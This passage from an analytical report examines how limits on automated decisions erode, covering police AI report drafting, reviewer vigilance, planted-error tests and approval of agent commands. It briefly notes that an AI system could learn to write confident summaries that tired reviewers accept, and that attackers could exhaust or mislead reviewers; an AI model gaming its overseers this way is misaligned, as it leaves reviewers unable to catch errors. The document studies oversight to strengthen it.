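| Personal agents that buy and send email | Looser | None known. Competition is a sufficient explanation |
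| School bans | Tighter | None known |
| Anthropic's internal evaluations | Tighter | No. The company responded to incidents |

These cases show movement in both directions, but they are not a random sample, so counting the rows would not show which direction is more common. They also show that permission spreads much more easily within a programme or product than between fields. Utah could extend its sandbox because it already had an office, a model contract and companies waiting to apply. Anthropic could build auto mode on the habits of people who already used its agent. Nothing similar links prescriptions in Utah with credit decisions in Britain or shopping agents in California.

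The strong version of the "one field at a time" claim, that an exception in medicine makes the next one in law or commerce easier, therefore has little support so far. Separate decisions made under similar commercial pressure better explain the timing of these exceptions. This could change, since most of the exceptions are less than a year old and officials in other fields have had little time to cite them. Separate exceptions can still add up if each regulator checks only its own field and none asks how many decisions a person can still take to a human.

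## Warning signs of erosion and how to check them

A limit can be weak for years before anything goes wrong, so people who want to catch erosion early need signs that appear in ordinary records, such as who approved an exception or how long each review took. The wartime and AI cases suggest eight signs, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Earlier instance | What to look for in AI | Innocent explanation |
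|---|---|---|---|
| A policy approves what people already do | The British directive of February 1942 on bombing German cities | A rule change whose main support is that staff already ignore the old rule | The old rule served no purpose, and the practice is safe |
| Old words describe new acts | American orders of 1944 under which almost any sizeable German town contained a "military objective" | "Human in the loop" or "clinician-reviewed" for cases that nobody sees in advance | Officials openly redefined the term |
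| Temporary exceptions have no end date | Patriot's automatic mode, which crews adopted against Scuds in 1991 and still relied on in 2003 | Pilots and emergency settings that continue without new evidence | The emergency continues, or good evidence takes longer than planned |
| Approval moves to lower ranks | British bombing policy, which passed from the War Cabinet to the Air Staff | Junior managers signing exceptions that once needed a director | The cases have become routine |
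| Success means following the procedure | Air strikes in Iraq that followed careful rules while the coalition undercounted civilian deaths | Reports that count completed reviews but not wrong decisions | Outcomes take years to appear |
| Reviewers have too little time | The ten seconds or so that an Iranian air defence operator had before he fired at an airliner | Less time for each case, with no change in difficulty | Better displays or easier cases |
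| Proposers can retry after a refusal, but nobody revisits approvals | The German navy's successive gains in loosening the submarine rules in 1939 | Many repeat applications and no withdrawn permissions | Each new proposal answered the last objection |
| One field's approval serves as evidence in another | Utah's use of pharmacists' emergency refills to support routine AI refills | Applications that cite an approval elsewhere but leave out its conditions | The risks really are the same |

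An outsider can check several of these warning signs by comparing the dates, signatures and definitions in documents with the original rule. It is much harder to find out whether reviewers would catch a mistake, and some organisations don't keep the records that would show this.

### Police reports with no first draft

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells software called Draft One that drafts police reports from the cameras' audio. The officer corrects the draft and signs a statement that they have reviewed it. *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) notes that the software's default settings exclude incidents involving felonies or arrests. Axon executives said publicly that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most were using the software for all incidents.

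Axon also lets agencies test whether officers read the drafts. The software can insert an absurd sentence, such as one about a flying squirrel, which the officer has to find and delete. Axon's chief executive conceded that most agencies did not want this test. In Colorado, Westword (2025) found that police in Arvada and Westminster had disabled it, while police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it.

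The digital rights group EFF (2025) found that Axon's Draft One deletes its draft when the officer closes the window, so nobody can later count the mistakes that officers corrected or let through. An Axon manager said this was "by design", to spare customers "disclosure headaches". The logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list which reports had started as AI drafts. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required each report to include a line disclosing the use of AI. Some departments have switched off the tools that show which reports AI wrote, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025).

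There are innocent explanations. Axon points out that an officer using a word processor doesn't save every draft either. Departments may have lifted the restrictions because the reports were good, or rejected the test because they feared a planted error would end up in court. But without the drafts, neither the departments nor their critics can show who is right.

Two states have since passed laws on AI-written police reports, according to EFF. California requires departments to keep the first draft, which lets auditors compare it with the final report. Utah requires a disclaimer, which makes the reports easier to find, and requires officers to certify that they checked the report for accuracy. The certification adds little, since officers using Draft One were already signing something similar.

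### When the rejection rate falls

Suppose a reviewer checks 480 of an AI system's decisions a day, spending one minute on each. At first she rejects 6 percent of them, but a year later she rejects only 0.5 percent. She may be paying less attention, or the system may have improved. If she never rejects a correct decision, her rejection rate equals the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she catches, so the rejection rate alone can't show which of the two has fallen.

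A supervisor can plant known errors among the cases to tell whether a reviewer is finding fewer errors because the system has improved or because she is missing more of them. Suppose she finds errors in 6 percent of the system's decisions at first and 0.5 percent a year later, while the share of planted errors she catches falls from 80 percent to 30 percent. The system's error rate has then fallen from 6 ÷ 0.8, or 7.5 percent, to 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.7 percent.

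| | At first | A year later | If the old error rate returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 7.5% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Share of errors she catches | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Cases she rejects | 6% | 0.5% | 2.25% |
| Cases in which an error gets through | 1.5% | 1.2% | 5.25% |
| Errors that get through in a day | about 7 | about 6 | about 25 |

The critic and the supplier are both right. Slightly fewer errors get through than before, so an organisation that looks only at results would see no reason to worry. But if a software update or unfamiliar cases brought back the old error rate, about 25 errors a day would get through instead of 7. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any particular failure gets past the reviewers.

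The calculation is sensitive to false alarms. If the later 0.5 percent of decisions she rejected included 0.2 percentage points of correct ones, the system's error rate would be 1 percent instead of 1.7. A supervisor can correct for this by having someone recheck the rejected cases. The calculation also requires planted errors that are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest other measures that require no planted errors. Supervisors can check whether review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, whether complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These measures are easy to collect, but faster review may only mean that a reviewer has gained experience. They also amount to surveillance of employees, and a manager could use them to punish slow workers, who may be slow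 because they are careful.

### Why careful people miss rare mistakes

A conscientious reviewer can also get worse at catching errors because there are fewer to catch. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent. The share of targets that people missed then quadrupled. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. Improving an AI system can therefore weaken the human check on it, even if nobody reduces the reviewers' time or training.

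People also tend to trust a machine's answer over evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that its strength varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

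*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of human approval in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

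The automatic check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. But the testers were working on a mock project, and people might do better when protecting their own work. In ordinary use, people reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its requests for permission. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that they consider a question more carefully when it seems worth answering. Asking fewer and better questions might work well, but the study did not test that.

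Anthropic gradually relaxed its rule of asking before each action. It released an automatic check as a research preview in March 2026 and to all users in July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, the check became the default for new sessions on several plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. This is a clear case of policy following practice, since users were already approving 97 percent of requests and starting a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks off.

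Anthropic still made this revision openly, and it was probably sound. The company published its reasons and tested the new arrangement against the purpose of the old rule, which was to stop harmful commands. However, it again used current practice as the baseline, rather than the best human review it could have designed. It also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

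Inattentive approval can also make a system worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, a system may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers will accept. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

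### How law can make review worse

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without asking whether the two will work well together. Lawmakers assume the person will contribute judgment and the machine will contribute speed. But the machine may be too fast for the person to judge anything, or the person may introduce bias into decisions that had been consistent.

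A Michigan state system accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement, and an audit later found that 93 percent of those accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 percent were still wrong. The reviewers may have prevented many false accusations, and the two groups of cases may also have differed, but the process was unreliable even with a reviewer.

The law can reward a company for having a reviewer, even an ineffective one. A 2016 American law exempts some medical software from Food and Drug Administration approval if its designers intend clinicians to be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. Developers at Duke University worked with officials to make sure their sepsis warning system qualified. The exemption is reasonable if clinicians can check the recommendations, but it depends on what the designers intend rather than on what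 happens on a busy ward.

Liability can have a similar effect. If the law holds whoever made the final decision liable, a company has a reason to give that role to a person who can take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such people a "moral crumple zone". In 2017, the American destroyer *John McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, and the Navy charged the destroyer's captain with homicide. A confusing navigation system had contributed to the crash, but the Navy later installed a modified version on more ships.

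A human reviewer can also protect a bad decision from challenge. American courts have struck down some government decisions because nobody could explain how an algorithm had reached them. Such a challenge is harder to win once an official has signed the decision, even if the official can't explain the algorithm either.

Other rules discourage reviewers from disagreeing. Many American states require doctors to consult a database before prescribing opioids, and one widely used system gives each patient a risk score. Its maker insists that the doctor decides, but a doctor who ignores a high score risks prosecution. If doctors rarely disagree with the score, the reason could be fear of prosecution, which more training in spotting errors would not change.

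Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first specify what the human overseer is there to do. An overseer who corrects errors needs the power to change the result, while one who explains a decision needs to understand it but may not need that power. Others are there so that the affected person can deal with a human being, or to slow the process down. Planted errors test only the overseer's ability to correct errors. If a rule exists so that a rejected applicant can hold someone responsible, a better test is to follow some rejected applicants and see whether they reach a person who can answer them.

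American railway rules are an example of serious regulation of human review. They require designers of some train control systems to keep operators actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, and to tell them promptly what the automation has done and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later check them against experience. These rules are expensive to write and follow, and they come from an industry where mistakes can kill people, so they would be excessive for a chatbot that sorts customer complaints.

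### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to write down the baseline before granting the first exception, including the limit's purpose and how well the old arrangement worked. Maintaining the comparison takes more work. If an organisation gave a random 2 percent of its 480 daily cases a thorough ten-minute human review, the reviews would take about 96 minutes, or a fifth of one reviewer's day. The organisation could then compare every later change with the original arrangement, and some of its staff would keep the skills that the old rule relied on.

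An expiry date creates uncertainty for companies and for the people who use their services, and officials may come to renew everything automatically. It also works only if the organisation can still do without the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar argument about whole societies, saying that delegation alone does not mean a permanent loss of control, since people may keep real decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A hospital could test whether it can still do without its system by running without it for one day a year, and if it can't, the expiry date is not a real safeguard.

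A public log of exceptions would record who approved each one, on what conditions, when it expires, and how many times it was refused first. It would expose repeated proposals like those in the example of the sixteen small steps. But applicants could also use the log as a list of precedents, so it should show conditions and refusals as prominently as approvals. Armies and companies will want to keep some entries secret, sometimes for good reasons. A confidential log that legislators or auditors can read would be weaker but still useful.

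Requiring senior approval prevents officials from crossing a line unnoticed, but only if they seldom need to ask for it. A minister who must approve 200 exceptions a year will read few of them carefully, and urgent cases will wait. Senior approval should be reserved for crossing a recognised firebreak, such as allowing the first decisions that no person reviews in advance. Lower-ranking officials can approve changes that don't cross one.

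#### Testing the reviewers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing, like any other part of the process. Airports in many countries already test their luggage screeners with software that inserts images of guns or explosives into scans of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted a fake. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low must retrain.

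Planted errors may improve review as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers added 50 displays with planted Ts to 250 ordinary ones, students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. A second experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it. Planting obvious errors such as flying squirrels is therefore unlikely to make a police officer better at noticing a misquoted threat.

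Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. Most of this research involves looking for objects in pictures, so it may not apply to reviewing loan decisions or legal documents. An organisation that plants errors must also make sure the ones reviewers miss never reach a real patient or customer.

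Some changes to the review itself are simpler. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the system's, give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and have enough time to think. Someone else should then audit a sample of their approvals. These steps slow review, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

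#### Deciding in advance when to reverse

Before an organisation has any results to defend, it should decide what result would make it withdraw an exception. Suppose it plants 20 errors a month for each reviewer and acts if the reviewer catches fewer than 12. If each catch is independent, a reviewer who catches 80 percent on average would fail by chance about one month in 100, and one who had fallen to 30 percent would pass only about one month in 200. But a reviewer who had slipped to 60 percent would fail only about two months in five, so detecting a moderate decline requires more planted errors or several months of results.

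A failed test should lead to action, which should depend on how many reviewers fail. A single tired reviewer may need a break or a lighter workload. If most reviewers fail, the organisation should stop counting their approval as a safeguard and either redesign the review or reduce what the system may do. It should not lower the pass mark to match current performance, since that would be an example of the first warning sign in the table, a policy that approves what people already do.

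### Signs chosen in hindsight

These signs come mostly from cases where limits weakened, and people can usually find warnings in hindsight. Some signs also appeared where limits held. Eisenhower moved approval to lower ranks by giving certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, but nobody used them. Other limits failed without warning. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, with no smaller exceptions beforehand.

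A warning sign is weaker evidence of erosion if it also appears often in limits that hold. Suppose one limit in five erodes over ten years, and a sign appears in 80 percent of the limits that erode and 40 percent of those that don't. Among 100 limits, it would appear in 16 that erode and 32 that hold. Seeing the sign would therefore raise the chance of erosion from 20 to 33 percent, which would justify an audit but probably not cancelling a programme. These figures are invented, and a count from real cases could show the sign to be much more or less useful. Several signs together would be stronger evidence, but less so if they share a cause. A staff shortage, for example, could both shorten reviews and push approvals down to junior managers.

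A fairer test would start with a list of current limits on AI, including some that look secure. Before collecting any data, researchers would publish a definition of each warning sign, stating which record to check and what threshold to use, such as two renewals without new evidence. They would then score each limit for these signs. Years later, other people who had not seen the scores would judge which limits had eroded. If the signs were as common among the limits that held as among those that eroded, they would be useless as warnings.

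Strict remedies can also block benefits. If a failed test had forced Anthropic to return to asking users about every command, it would have replaced a check that caught 89 percent of dangerous commands with one that caught 13.6 percent. In the example of the reviewer, the system improved so much that fewer errors got through even after her attention declined, so going back to the old system would make the results worse. Reversal should therefore mean moving to whichever arrangement best serves the limit's purpose, even if that is a second automatic check.

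That answer does not help with limits that serve a purpose error rates don't measure, such as keeping a person answerable. Discovering that an exception was a mistake also takes time. A company can reasonably experiment with drafts that a person can correct next week, but the case for rigid limits is stronger for decisions that nobody can undo.
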